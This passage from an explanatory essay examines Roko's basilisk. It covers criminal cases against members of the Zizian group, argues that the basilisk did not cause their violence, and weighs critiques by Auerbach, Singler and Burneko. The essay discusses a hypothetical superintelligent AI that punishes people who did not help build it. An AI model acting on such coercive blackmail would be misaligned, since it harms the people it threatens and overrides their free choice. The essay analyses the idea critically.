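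Some of LaSota's followers face charges over killings, and LaSota faces other charges. In June 2026, Ramer reported for the Associated Press that Pennsylvania prosecutors had charged a member of the group over the 2022 deaths of her parents (*A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*). The authorities don't believe she acted alone.

In Vermont, prosecutors accuse Teresa Youngblut of killing David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, after a traffic stop in January 2025. *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (Keays, 2026) reports that Youngblut could face the death penalty if convicted. In late September 2026, the judge held the first hearing in more than a year and said she was concerned about how slowly the government was sharing its evidence with the defence. She set another hearing for 23 November. In July, a defence lawyer had written that there were reasons to doubt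 the accuracy of law enforcement officers' accounts of the events (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*).

LaSota is in custody in Maryland. She will represent herself in a federal gun case there, according to Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026). In January 2026, she also attended a pretrial hearing on trespassing, gun and drug charges. Fenton calls her the alleged leader of a group linked to six deaths, but none of these charges is for killing anyone.

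There is little reason to think that the basilisk caused the violence. LaSota, whose fears *The New York Times* quoted, is not among the people charged with the killings. Taken at face value, LaSota's fear was a reason to stop trying to save the world, and it doesn't explain why anyone would shoot a border agent or kill their parents. More than 1,500 people in the 2016 survey alone knew the argument, so if it does make people violent, it does so very rarely. Journalists also read LaSota's blog closely because of the deaths, and anyone who searches a notorious person's writings for strange beliefs is likely to find some, whether or not those beliefs had anything to do with the crimes.

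A broader set of ideas might still have contributed. Anna Salamon, director of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, told Beam that some people see only two possible futures, in which AI either brings utopia or kills everyone. She thought this was already "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Her concern applies to anyone who thinks this way, including people who have never heard of the basilisk.

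### Criticising the argument or the people

Auerbach's article in *Slate* criticises both the argument and the people who discuss it. He recognises that the argument depends on a chain of assumptions, because he says the basilisk can threaten only someone who accepts all of its preconditions. He also recognises that Yudkowsky banned the topic because he thought the idea dangerous, not because he expected such an AI to exist. But Auerbach is wrong that someone committed to timeless decision theory makes the blackmail more likely by thinking about it. Accepting the theory doesn't tell her whether the AI is bluffing, and she could accept it and still refuse to be blackmailed.

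Auerbach doesn't count or identify the believers, but he quotes a friend's suggestion that belief in the basilisk may be a "referendum on autism". In the 2016 survey, autistic respondents were more likely than others to have felt anxious about the basilisk, but anxiety disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder raised the likelihood much more. In any case, diagnosing the people who believe an argument can't show which of its steps is false.

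The anthropologist Beth Singler studies the community's reactions in *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*. She uses the term "implicit religion" for commitments that take a religious form among people who consider themselves secular. Her example is the expectation that the singularity will be a being with aims of its own. She sees this as in tension with the community's open atheism, since its members hope to perfect human reason and look down on religion.

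Singler studied how people interpreted the argument. Her findings don't show whether it is sound, since a prediction can resemble a religious story and still be true. But the resemblance may help explain why the basilisk stays in people's minds, because a powerful judge who knows what everyone did and punishes those who failed to help is a familiar figure.

Albert Burneko comes closest to attacking a particular assumption in the chain. His *What If We Could Have A Future?* (Defector, 2026) responds to two Anthropic researchers who had said publicly that AI might kill everyone within a decade. He objects to people who "extend fixed conclusions about what humanity is like" into an indefinite future and then react to that future as though it had already happened. In his view, they never seriously consider that people might decide together not to allow a technology this dangerous.

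This is a good objection to the first link in Roko's chain, that people will build a superintelligence. Whether they do depends partly on decisions that nobody has made yet, so a forecaster shouldn't treat it as settled. But she can allow for those decisions by giving the link a probability below 1, and she may still think that governments and companies are unlikely to agree to stop. Burneko's objection works against anyone who treats superintelligence as certain, but it gives no reason to avoid forecasting human choices.

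Burneko also repeats the mistake Bensinger tried to correct by presenting the basilisk as a reason to help build the AI. Roko wanted people to choose a different design, which is the kind of decision Burneko says such thinkers leave out. Much of the rest of his article is about their character and motives. He calls them "the most exhausting humans who ever lived" and suspects them of marketing and self-importance. Even if he is right about them, that doesn't make any step of the argument less likely.
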